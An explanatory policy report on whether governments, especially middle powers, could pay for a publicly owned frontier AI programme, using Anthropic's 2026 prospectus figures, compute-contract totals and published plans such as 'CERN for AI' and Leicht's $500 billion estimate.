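# Could governments pay for a large publicly owned frontier AI programme?

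## What the question asks

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models about as capable as the best that exist at the time. These models can write software, answer questions in science and law, and carry out long tasks on a computer. Private companies build the leading ones. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, counted five developers at the frontier of computing power in late 2025, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A publicly owned frontier AI programme would be an organisation that builds such models and in which one or more governments hold the controlling share.

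The question is whether a state, or a group of states, could finance a large publicly owned frontier AI programme and keep paying for it every year alongside hospitals, pensions, defence and interest on existing debt. It arises mostly for the middle powers, which are rich or large countries other than the United States and China, such as the EU states, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The United States is home to the leading companies and can give them orders, and China has developers not far behind. A middle power that wants a frontier model under its own control would have to start from well behind the frontier.

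### Why governments took it up in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality at login, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The National Law Review, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos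 5* (2026), called the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

The interruption did little direct damage, since it lasted nineteen days and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. But it alarmed foreign politicians because it showed that Washington could interrupt access overnight, for reasons that had nothing to do with them. AI Frontiers noted in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) that rival parties in several countries called for home-grown AI. The French AI and Digital Council, in *Dependence Day?* (2026), urged France and Europe to build their own capabilities in frontier research. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's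 Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. In the same article, Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points in capability was worth the cost of a race.

The order heightened an existing concern. The European Commission had published a package of laws on technological independence nine days earlier. In the United States, the argument in the same months was instead about who would collect the profits of AI and whether the public should own part of the companies.

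### How a frontier model is made

Engineers train a frontier model rather than programming its abilities by hand. They set up a very large network of adjustable numbers, feed it examples, and have a computer correct the numbers each time the network gets something wrong. This takes compute, meaning computing power and the chips and data centres that supply it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of developing a model. Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the model through that data on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. Post-training then refines it, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. This stage needs less compute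 but much more human labour. Finally, the developer combines the model with other software and releases it. Answering each user's question then requires running the finished model on chips again, which is called inference. Inference has become more demanding because newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer.

The training run, the single large computation that produces a model, is a small part of the cost of developing it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final runs behind released models. The rest went on smaller experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. The pattern was similar at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, where final runs made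 up about 23 and 12 per cent of research compute.

Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. That is the same order of magnitude as OpenAI's spending on final training runs in 2024, and about a tenth of its spending on research compute. A government that budgeted only this amount would pay for the final training runs but not for the experiments engineers need to decide what to train.

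Some developers, called followers, skip part of the search for ideas that work and stay some months behind the frontier at much lower cost. A follower can learn which ideas worked from publications, rumours and newly hired staff, and it can train its own model on the answers of a better one. If copying saves experiments, a follower should use a larger share of its compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

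The obvious cheap option for a middle power is to be a follower, building domestic models that stay some months behind the frontier. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot*, an essay on what a sovereign frontier project would take, that this solves the wrong problem. If Washington cuts off access to the best models, a follower can no longer see what it is meant to copy, and if Washington leaves access open, importing the models is cheaper than copying them. The argument is good, but it leaves out temporary closures like the one in June, when access closed and reopened within three weeks. A follower's model would have been a useful backup for most purposes during that time.

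Whether or not it works at the frontier, an AI developer has to pay for chips, buildings, electricity, researchers and experiments long before it has anything to sell. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, against revenue of nearly $4.6 billion (The Korea Times, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs*, 2026). The company linked its higher revenue per dollar of compute in 2026 to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). It has signed computing agreements worth about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel (Business Standard, *Anthropic may spend $750 billion on computing costs as IPO plans advance*, 2026). If a public programme rented capacity on similar terms, future parliaments would be committed to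 the payments.

The programme would have to keep spending after its first good model, because a model counts as frontier only until competitors release better ones. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The relevant cost is therefore annual, and it may have to grow.

### What counts as public AI

People use "public AI" for several quite different things. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for the idea, defines it by three features: everyone can get access, the public has ultimate control, and what the money builds stays a public good permanently. Under that definition a well-kept public dataset could qualify. The definition is useful for asking whom a system serves, but it does not settle how large the bill is or who pays it. For that, one has to look at what the state actually buys:

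- A publicly owned developer. Governments hold the controlling share, so they choose the leadership, settle who may use the models, and bear the losses.
- Publicly owned computers that the state lends to researchers and companies. The borrowers own what they build. The EU's proposed "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, would widen access to compute in this way.
- Subsidies to private firms, which may be grants, cheap loans or a promise to buy the product.
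- Minority shareholdings. The state gets a share of the profits and perhaps some influence, but not control. OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of its shares, and Washington already holds about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, according to the Hindustan Times.
- Regulation, where the state owns nothing and sets the conditions under which others may build or sell. The June order was regulation of a very blunt sort.

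The question of whether governments could pay for their own frontier programme concerns only the publicly owned developer. The other four matter because a government may choose one of them instead, or may adopt one as a step towards a publicly owned developer.

These distinctions are not perfectly sharp. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June that the US government take 50 per cent of large AI companies, with seats on their boards, which comes very close to control. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually begins with small stakes, subsidies and security vetoes, and that by this measure it has already begun. Control may well accumulate this way, but Kalash also wants governments to hold their stakes through a separate fund with capped or suspended voting rights. A stake on those terms would not turn into control however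 long the state kept it. Public money does not guarantee domestic ownership either. Darling (2026), in *Who owns the future?*, found that more than a third of the companies backed by Britain's flagship AI fund are US-owned.

Whether a substitute will do depends on what the government is worried about. The Business Times' *Who should own AI?* sets out the case that the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett made for nationalising parts of the industry. They feared catastrophic misuse and the political power of a handful of firms, and they thought the public deserved a share of the returns because it had paid for the early research and supplied the training data. The state can secure that share through shareholdings or taxes without building anything. Regulation can address much of the concern about misuse, at least where the government has authority over the companies. The fear of losing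 access to foreign models is harder to address. If Germany had owned 5 per cent of Anthropic on 12 June, it would still have lost access to Fable 5. Lending out public computers would help only if someone in the country could train a frontier model on them.

### Two budgets and three tests

A programme might cost between $12 billion and $125 billion a year. The lower budget is roughly Anthropic's annualised spending on compute for training, research and internal use in early 2026, based on an estimate by Tom's Hardware. The upper budget comes from Leicht's rough figure of $500 billion over four years for a coalition of middle powers to reach the frontier. It is about ten times larger partly because it includes building the data centres and hiring the people, while the lower budget covers only compute for a company that already has its staff and know-how.

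"Could governments pay?" then breaks into three tests, and a programme has to pass all of them.

One question is whether the economy has the necessary resources, namely electricity, construction capacity and engineers, or can buy them abroad. Money alone does not guarantee them. Leicht thinks willing middle powers could plausibly find the energy, talent and funds, but the chips would have to come through one American firm, Nvidia, and the US government could forbid the sale.

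The question can also be about budget law and lenders. Many governments work under a fiscal rule, a legal or self-imposed limit on their deficit, debt or spending. Even without one, investors may demand higher interest from a state that borrows too much. A government's fiscal space is how much more it can borrow or tax without breaking its rules or losing lenders' confidence, and a rich country can have very little of it.

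The last question is whether political support would hold for as long as the work takes. Leicht calls raising the money "technically simple and politically difficult". He expects a frontier model to take about two years from launch if things go well, and the original enthusiasm to fade in the meantime. An election, a recession or a scandal could come in that time, when the programme would have little to show.

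A country can pass the test of resources and still be barred by its own fiscal rule from borrowing all the money it needs. A hypothetical country has a national income of $2 trillion a year, good engineers, spare electricity and a supplier willing to sell it chips. It passes on resources, because the lower budget would take $12 billion, or 0.6 per cent of its income. Its fiscal rule caps the deficit at 3 per cent of income, or $60 billion, and the deficit is already $57 billion, so it can borrow only $3 billion more. The government must find the other $9 billion through taxes or spending cuts, or persuade parliament to exempt the programme from the rule.

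Suppose parliament grants the exemption, lenders do not object, and the programme starts. After two years and $24 billion, it has a model somewhat behind the frontier. The opposition campaigns on hospital waiting lists, wins the election and cancels the programme. The country had the resources and a lawful way to spend them, but it could not pay for a frontier programme in the sense that matters, because it stopped paying before the programme reached the frontier.

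A neighbour of the same size might have low debt, no fiscal rule and voters who support the programme, but still fail because nobody will sell it the chips. Neither country would get far alone at the upper budget of $125 billion, which is 6.25 per cent of a $2 trillion national income and more than double the deficit that the first country's law allows.

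## What company accounts show about the cost

Until October 2026, outsiders knew the costs of frontier AI mostly from leaks and estimates. Anthropic then filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, and a week later filed an amended version with results for July to September. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, OpenAI has put off its share sale until 2027, so for now the best evidence comes from a single company. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the 2026 figures are interim and unaudited.

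### Half a year of spending at Anthropic

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware split the compute by use. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion. Free access to Claude, the company's chatbot, cost at most an estimated $640 million. Subtracting both leaves the part that a public programme would have to match:

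$8.95 billion − $2.38 billion − $0.64 billion = $5.93 billion

That money went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The amount is a minimum because the figure for free access is a maximum. Outsiders cannot break it down much further because Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides them. The Financial Times reported a similar split, with about a quarter of the capacity serving paying customers, according to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*.

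Doubling the half-year figure gives $11.86 billion a year. Rounded up, this is the lower budget of $12 billion.

Staff costs come on top of this. Anthropic's operating costs for the half-year were about $17 billion (its revenue plus its operating loss of $693 million). Compute accounted for $8.95 billion of that. Another $3.2 billion went on sales, marketing and partnerships, much of it in fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude. A public programme would need little of this spending. The remaining $5 billion or so covered salaries, share awards, offices and everything else. Epoch AI, which categorises AI companies' spending, could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from the rest. If a public programme needed half of that $5 billion every six months, its budget would rise from $12 billion to $17 billion a year.

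The lower budget also leaves out the cost of running the finished model for ministries, hospitals or the public. It is also out of date. Anthropic's compute cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, which is more than in the previous six months combined. If research and internal use took two-thirds of that, as they did in the first half, they cost about $26 billion on an annual basis. Their share may have been lower, because Anthropic bought a lot of extra capacity that quarter, which it usually does when customers want more than it can supply. Still, the lower budget was probably well short of Anthropic's own research spending by the autumn of the year it comes from.

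The lower budget is best understood as the cost of being one of the smaller frontier developers in early 2026. It was too small to match OpenAI, whose compute commitments for 2026 came to about $50 billion for all purposes.

### Contracts for future compute

Anthropic has signed contracts for far more compute than it uses today. Published totals run from about $400 billion to $900 billion, mostly because they count different things:

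- $417 billion covers agreements that Anthropic signed between the end of 2025 and the October filing. They last from one year to 20.
- $518 billion is what Anthropic expected in September to spend with six partners over a decade. Reuters found the figure in a confidential draft of the prospectus, and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* carried the story. Anthropic could not cancel about 80 per cent of this, or would owe it whether or not it used the capacity.
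- $542 billion to $567 billion is the $417 billion plus $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity due between 2028 and 2031, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.
- $782 billion to $807 billion is the sum that Tom's Hardware got by adding up every deal named in the first filing. It mixes guaranteed minimums with upper limits and estimates. MarketWatch also reached $807 billion, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warned readers not to treat that as a fixed liability.
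- $895.4 billion is Anthropic's own total for purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of them for compute. The company had left this number blank in October. It later raised it to $900.9 billion, with another $150 billion to $175 billion in agreements that have no fixed dollar amount, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

Business Standard's figure of about $450 billion, for agreements over seven to ten years, is near the bottom of this range. The company's own total is the best one to use, but it was still changing. The commitment to Google alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings.

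A finance ministry would want to know the annual cost, which none of these totals gives. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five deals with the largest stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. The estimate spreads each deal evenly over its term, except the one with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company, which it counts at the full monthly rate of $3.1 billion.

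| Supplier | Amount | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | $37 billion |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | five years | $32 billion |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16 billion |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | $7 billion |

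Anthropic's payment schedule gives a similar figure. The company expects to incur $447.5 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. That averages $105 billion a year over four and a quarter years. After the first year, the average rises to about $116 billion, not far below the upper budget of $125 billion.

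Most of this is firm. However, either side can end the SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice from early 2027, and without it the $103 billion falls to $66 billion. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion in arrangements that can be terminated or that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits.

### How fast the price of the frontier is rising

The contracts cover compute for customers as well as for research, so a public programme would not have to match all of it. Suppose that research and internal use keep taking two-thirds, as they did in the first half of 2026. The research bill then develops roughly like this, at annual rates:

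- $2.4 billion in the first half of 2025
- $12 billion in the first half of 2026
- $46 billion in the year to September 2027
- $77 billion on average from then until the end of 2030

Research's two-thirds share is a guess for the later years, as Anthropic may well use more of its chips to serve customers if demand keeps growing. But even at a third, research would cost about $23 billion in the year to September 2027, nearly double the lower budget. A public project that started in 2027 and took the two years Leicht expects would be competing with the spending of 2029. If a parliament approved $12 billion a year based on the 2026 accounts, the model would probably be behind the frontier by the time it was ready.

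Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute bill had grown from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. OpenAI's has tripled each year. Two more years of fourfold growth would bring Anthropic's bill to about $640 billion a year, while the whole industry's capital spending on AI is only now approaching $1 trillion. Epoch AI has pointed out that the leading developers were able to grow so quickly because they started with a small share of the world's AI compute. Once they hold most of it, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips and builds data centres.

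Anthropic spent about $22 billion on compute in the year to September 2026 and has commitments of $69.8 billion due the following year, roughly three times as much. After that, its schedule of committed payments is much flatter, which implies that growth in its compute spending will slow unless it signs more contracts.

A shortage of private money might also slow frontier AI development, but there was little sign of one in 2026. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Demand is the bigger uncertainty. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said early in the year that a company that bought compute for tenfold annual growth and got fivefold growth would go bankrupt. If a leading company went bankrupt, the frontier would become cheaper to reach and a government with cash might be able to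 buy chips at a discount, but it would be unwise to plan a budget around that possibility.

### Headline training costs and the price of following

Public debate about the cost of AI often turns on a much smaller number, the cost of training one particular model. Analysts usually work this out from the outside. Denain and Wu used the following formula:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of that speed in use × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

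Suppose a training run needs 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and each chip can do at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second but runs at a quarter of that speed in practice. Dividing the number of operations by the actual speed, and then by 3,600 to convert seconds to hours, gives about 3.3 million chip-hours. At $2.25 per chip-hour, the run costs about $7.5 million.

The $7.5 million cost of training this hypothetical model covers only the final run, and a government would need much more to develop one. Final runs accounted for between 10 per cent (OpenAI) and 23 per cent (MiniMax) of research compute. At those shares, the developer would have spent between $33 million and $75 million on research compute, in addition to researchers' pay.

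The shares are rough estimates, because Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently the chips ran and what they cost to rent, and for some models they also had to estimate the number of operations. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40 per cent of the company's estimated training costs. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent, with a plausible range of 6 to 24 per cent. A cautious reading is that the headline number needs to be multiplied by roughly four to ten, and possibly more.

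MiniMax and Z.ai also provide the best available evidence of what a follower spends. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Their final training runs would have cost about $32 million and $27 million. OpenAI's research compute bill for 2024 was about 35 times MiniMax's and 23 times Z.ai's.

The lower budget is more than fifty times what either company spent on research compute. The companies' figures are out of date, and they exclude staff and, in Z.ai's case, the servers it owned. But even if followers' costs have since grown fourfold in a year, as Anthropic's compute bill has, they would be between $560 million and $860 million, which any middle power could afford.

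Followers may keep their costs down partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Anthropic also estimates that between 5 and 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint's article suggests that these customers probably include other developers training on Claude's answers. A ministry could hardly use distillation in this way secretly, and doing so openly would invite a dispute with the United States. A public follower that kept to the rules would have to run more of its own experiments or generate its own training data. The two Chinese companies' spending is therefore closer to a minimum for a public follower than to a forecast.

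### Replacing the chips

Anthropic rents most of its compute, so its yearly bill already includes a charge for chips going out of date. A government that bought its own chips would instead pay a large sum at the start and another each time it replaced them.

Suppose a government spends $30 billion on a cluster, a large group of chips wired together to work on one job. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. On that estimate, $30 billion buys about 0.6 gigawatts. If the government has to replace the cluster every five years, accountants spread the price over those years and record $6 billion a year as depreciation. The cluster's value in the accounts falls to $24 billion after one year, $18 billion after two, and zero after five.

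The cash payments follow a quite different pattern. The government pays all $30 billion at the start and nothing more for four years, then needs another $30 billion. This is a permanent commitment of $6 billion a year, half of the lower budget, before electricity, repairs and staff, although to voters, and possibly to the finance ministry, the first purchase looks like a one-off investment such as a bridge. If the government borrows the money at 4 per cent and repays it in equal instalments over the five years, the cost rises to $6.7 billion a year.

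The annual charge depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. Spreading the $30 billion over three years gives $10 billion a year, and spreading it over seven gives $4.3 billion. Anthropic's leases from Broadcom run for five years, which suggests that the companies expect the chips to be worth using for at least that long. This is thin evidence, since a lease can be shorter than the life of the equipment. Chips that are too slow for the next training run may still be good enough to answer users' questions. The buildings and power lines last much longer than the chips. If $10 billion of the $30 billion went on buildings that last 20 years, and the chips lasted five, the annual charge would fall from $6 billion to $4.5 billion.

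Replacing the cluster at the same price would only keep spending constant. Newer chips would do more computation for the same money, but competitors would be buying them too and, judging by current contracts, spending several times as much.

### Would a public body pay more or less than Anthropic?

A public programme would probably have few customers, so it would spend less on serving them but also earn less from them. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving its customers in the first half of 2026, and a developer that supplied only government departments and universities could avoid most of that. Anthropic's customers paid it $16.3 billion over the same period. After the cost of serving them, the company kept about 85 cents of every dollar, which covered nearly all of its spending on research and staff. Its investors have therefore had to pay for very little so far. They valued the company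 at about $1.5 trillion when it listed, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand.

A public programme with the same research and no customers would have spent less in total than Anthropic, but taxpayers would have had to provide at least $5.93 billion in those six months, plus salaries. Anthropic's revenue covered all but $693 million of its operating costs. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases, and it doesn't appear in a budget that lists only spending.

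Staff could also cost more, because Anthropic pays its people partly in shares, which a public body could not easily do. In the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion, but a profit of $4.08 billion on its adjusted measure. That measure leaves out share awards and the cost of matching employees' donations to charity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Donation matching accounts for at least $2 billion of the $5.34 billion difference, so share awards could have been worth up to $3.3 billion, or about $600,000 for each of the roughly 5,300 people who worked there in September. Some researchers would accept less to work for their own country, but Anthropic's accounts don't show how many.

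A new team's inexperience could also raise the cost. If final training runs take 10 per cent of research compute, as at OpenAI, the lower budget divides into $1.2 billion for final runs and $10.8 billion for everything else, mostly experiments. A new team that needed twice as many experiments to learn the same things would spend $22.8 billion, while one that could skip half of them by copying others' findings would spend $6.6 billion. Both seem possible, and a programme might well start with the savings and lose them as it got closer to the frontier, where there are fewer people to copy.

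The new team would also lack Anthropic's best tool, Claude, which wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. A public programme could rent Claude or a rival model to do the same work, but it would then depend on American models to build their replacement, and another order like the one in June could stop the work partway through.

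Most rich countries could probably borrow more cheaply in their own name than Anthropic can through its current financing deals. Much of Anthropic's future capacity relies on a separate company that borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom guarantees the debt. Two such deals raised $35 billion and $63 billion, according to the Hindustan Times.

Governments would lose some of that advantage if they could promise money only one year at a time. Anthropic blamed its return to an operating loss in the third quarter mainly on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which it said "costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Long contracts are cheaper because the buyer takes on the risk of not needing the chips. If a government signed one and a later parliament cancelled the programme, the country could go on paying for unused compute.

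## Published plans and their price tags

Several groups have estimated the cost of a public programme, with figures from $150,000 for a pilot to $500 billion for a full programme. None is a finance ministry. Most want such a programme to exist, which gives them some reason to keep their estimates low. The highest figure comes from a sceptic.

### Plans costing tens of billions or less

The cheapest plan is *Airbus for AI*, in which Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Public AI Company" modelled on Airbus, the aircraft maker that several European governments set up together. Countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain would merge the AI laboratories and companies they already support, and offer the result as one product. A starting team of ten could build a first version in three months from open models, which anyone can download, with about $150,000 of computing. Tan and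 colleagues gave no total for the later stages. They estimated that training a leading model would cost $2 billion, but thought this should wait because existing open models are good enough to start with.

Each country would take part through a national body, either a public laboratory or a private company such as France's Mistral. Governments could contribute by buying shares, promising to use the models, or lending data and computers. If most members were private companies, governments might not hold a controlling share. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from AI, supported Tan's work on the brief with a grant.

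The plan looks cheap mainly because governments have already paid for the computers. Tan and colleagues cite more than $18 billion of public commitments to AI infrastructure in the G7 countries in 2024 and 2025. Using those machines still has an opportunity cost, because training the joint model would leave less computing time for the scientists who use them now.

The first itemised budget dates from 2024. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, proposed a European institution modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that its member states finance jointly. They priced it at €30–35 billion over three years, with a detailed total of €31.5 billion:

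- €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", at €65,000 each
- €5 billion for the connections between them
- €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and on-site power equipment
- €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year
- €1.5 billion for electricity
- €1 billion for maintenance and administration

This averages €10.5 billion a year, close to the lower budget of $12 billion. The match is partly a coincidence, since the lower budget reflects one company's compute bill two years later. Most of the items follow from the stated assumptions, but the electricity cost does not. Chips that draw 470 megawatts and run 80 per cent of the time would use about 12.4 billion kilowatt-hours in three years, including an extra quarter for cooling. At the assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about €0.9 billion. If this is an error, it hardly affects the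 total.

Spending would be very uneven, because €24.5 billion of it would go on chips and buildings. Juijn and colleagues thought this number of chips would make the institution's infrastructure competitive with that of the leading companies by 2026. That target was modest even in 2024, because Google alone had ordered at least 400,000 of the same superchips.

*Building CERN for AI*, the International Center for Future Generations' follow-up from early 2025, would leave ultimate control with member countries. The founders would be EU states and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The EU budget, national governments and companies would put up most of the money in advance, and countries that hosted a data centre might pay for it themselves. Later income could come from licensing models and renting out spare computers. The €30–35 billion would cover only three years, and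 the think tank expects AI chips to last about four. It therefore wants members to commit for longer, like CERN's members, who commit for at least seven years.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects how the cost of frontier AI would rise, but does not set a budget. Its 29 authors include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and several Oxford researchers, one of whom led the drafting. The projection starts from the 2025 costs of Elon Musk's xAI and assumes that costs will keep growing at their past rates of 2.4-fold a year for training runs and 1.9-fold for clusters.

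| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

These are prices for one run and one cluster, so a government cannot use them as annual budgets. They may also be too low. Abecassis and colleagues note that Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026, and that another forecaster expected clusters costing hundreds of billions by 2028.

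Under one published plan, a partnership of middle powers would pool existing and planned public computers. Members would contribute money, equipment, data or staff, and their access to the models could depend on how much they gave. The plan assumes that American companies will keep selling chips to the members.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that probably no middle power could sustain a frontier programme alone, short of "a war-time type of economy". The prices in the table do not support this by themselves, since a large European country could buy a $20.6 billion cluster. The claim depends on the cost of continuous experiments and repeated runs, which the blueprint leaves out. In the company accounts, final runs took 10–23 per cent of research compute. At those shares, a developer that made one $6.6 billion run in 2028 would spend roughly $29–66 billion on research compute that year. For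 a country with a national income of $2 trillion, the top of that range is 3.3 per cent of income, which would be very hard to sustain but is well short of a war economy.

### The $500 billion estimate

Leicht published his estimate in the days after the June order. The upper budget comes from this estimate, which covers several costs that the earlier plans omit.

| Item | Cost over four years | What it pays for |
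|---|---|---|
| Compute | $275–300 billion | About 3 million chips in secure data centres |
| Rented capacity | $25 billion | Computers to use until the new ones are ready |
| Company buyouts | $25 billion | Roughly half of the middle powers' AI sector |
| Staff | $65 billion | About 3,160 people |
| Electricity | $3 billion | Running the data centres |
| Grid and generation | $10 billion | New power lines and power stations |
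| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion | Other companies' models to write code for the first 18 months |
| Political support | $80 billion | Payments to people and industries that might object |
| Total | $486–511 billion | |

The four-year total works out to $122–128 billion a year, so $125 billion is a fair average. It is a less useful guide to any particular year, because buying chips and buying out companies would require large sums early on. The estimate also ends after four years, just when the programme would have to start replacing its oldest chips.

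Compute makes up more than half of the total, and the estimate depends on a single judgement. Leicht assumes that the project would need about as much compute as one major American developer had scheduled. The project would serve fewer users but might need more experiments. He adds that he is not an expert on data centres and that his numbers "might be off by a lot". His unit price is easier to check. The 3 million chips he budgets for would draw 5–6 gigawatts, so the compute would cost $46–60 billion per gigawatt, in line with the estimate of up to $50 billion given by Nvidia's chief executive.

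Leicht's $25 billion for renting compute seems reasonable as a stopgap. Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month to rent xAI's Colossus cluster, so $25 billion would rent a similar one for 20 months. The electricity budget looks too low. At the 7 cents per kilowatt-hour given in *CERN for AI*, the finished data centres would use about $3 billion of electricity a year, which is what Leicht budgets for all four years.

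His staff line does not quite add up either. It consists of $2.5 billion for about seven founders, $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, $40 billion for 3,000 other technical staff, and $10 billion to replace the shares that recruits would forfeit by leaving their employers. That comes to $62.5 billion, which he rounds up to $65 billion. The senior researchers would earn $5–8 million a year:

150 researchers × $5–8 million × 4 years = $3.0–4.8 billion

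This is less than half of the $10 billion Leicht allots. Each would have to earn nearly $17 million a year to use up the full amount. Correcting this line would cut the total by only about 1 per cent, and Leicht offers the staff figures as speculation about the order of magnitude. The $40 billion for other staff matters more, because it implies $3.3 million per person per year. Everything Anthropic spent in early 2026 apart from compute, sales and marketing came to about $2 million per head on an annual basis. Some extra pay in place of shares makes sense, but this premium is generous.

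The most unusual item is the $80 billion for political support, which Leicht describes as effectively "a package of bribes". It would cover cheaper electricity for industry, protection for households against higher bills, direct payments to people the project harms, and funding for regions that host data centres. Some governments were considering parts of this anyway, so a finance ministry might not charge all of it to the AI programme. Without the $80 billion, the programme would cost $102–108 billion a year. The earlier plans in effect assume that political support will cost nothing, which is probably too optimistic for a project that would compete with factories and households for electricity.

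Leicht's coalition would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. Member governments would pay most of the cost and own the resulting company, which would run like a private developer. Members that left early would lose their stake. If the company succeeded, governments could sell part of it to recover some of their money.

He invites supporters to read this as a plan and doubters to read it as a *reductio ad absurdum*, showing that the idea fails once someone writes down what it requires. He leans towards the second reading, since he expects that "none of this will happen". This makes the estimate harder to interpret than an ordinary budget. Someone who wants to show that half measures are futile has little reason to look for savings, and several of the items are generous round numbers. But his compute figure would be too low if the leading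 companies expanded beyond the plans he used, as he expects them to.

### Why the totals differ more than tenfold

The two itemised budgets are about $35 billion (at $1.10 to the euro) and $500 billion. They differ much more in the number of computers than in the price of each one.

| | Juijn and colleagues | Leicht |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 400,000 (two per superchip) | 3 million |
| Power, including cooling | about 0.6 gigawatts | 5–6 gigawatts |
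| Price per gigawatt | about €42 billion | $46–60 billion |
| Staff | 3,000 | about 3,160 |
| Average cost per person per year | €500,000 | about $5 million |
| Political support | not priced | $80 billion |

Compute accounts for about $260 billion of the $465 billion gap. Political support adds $80 billion, staff $60 billion, and buyouts and rented capacity another $50 billion.

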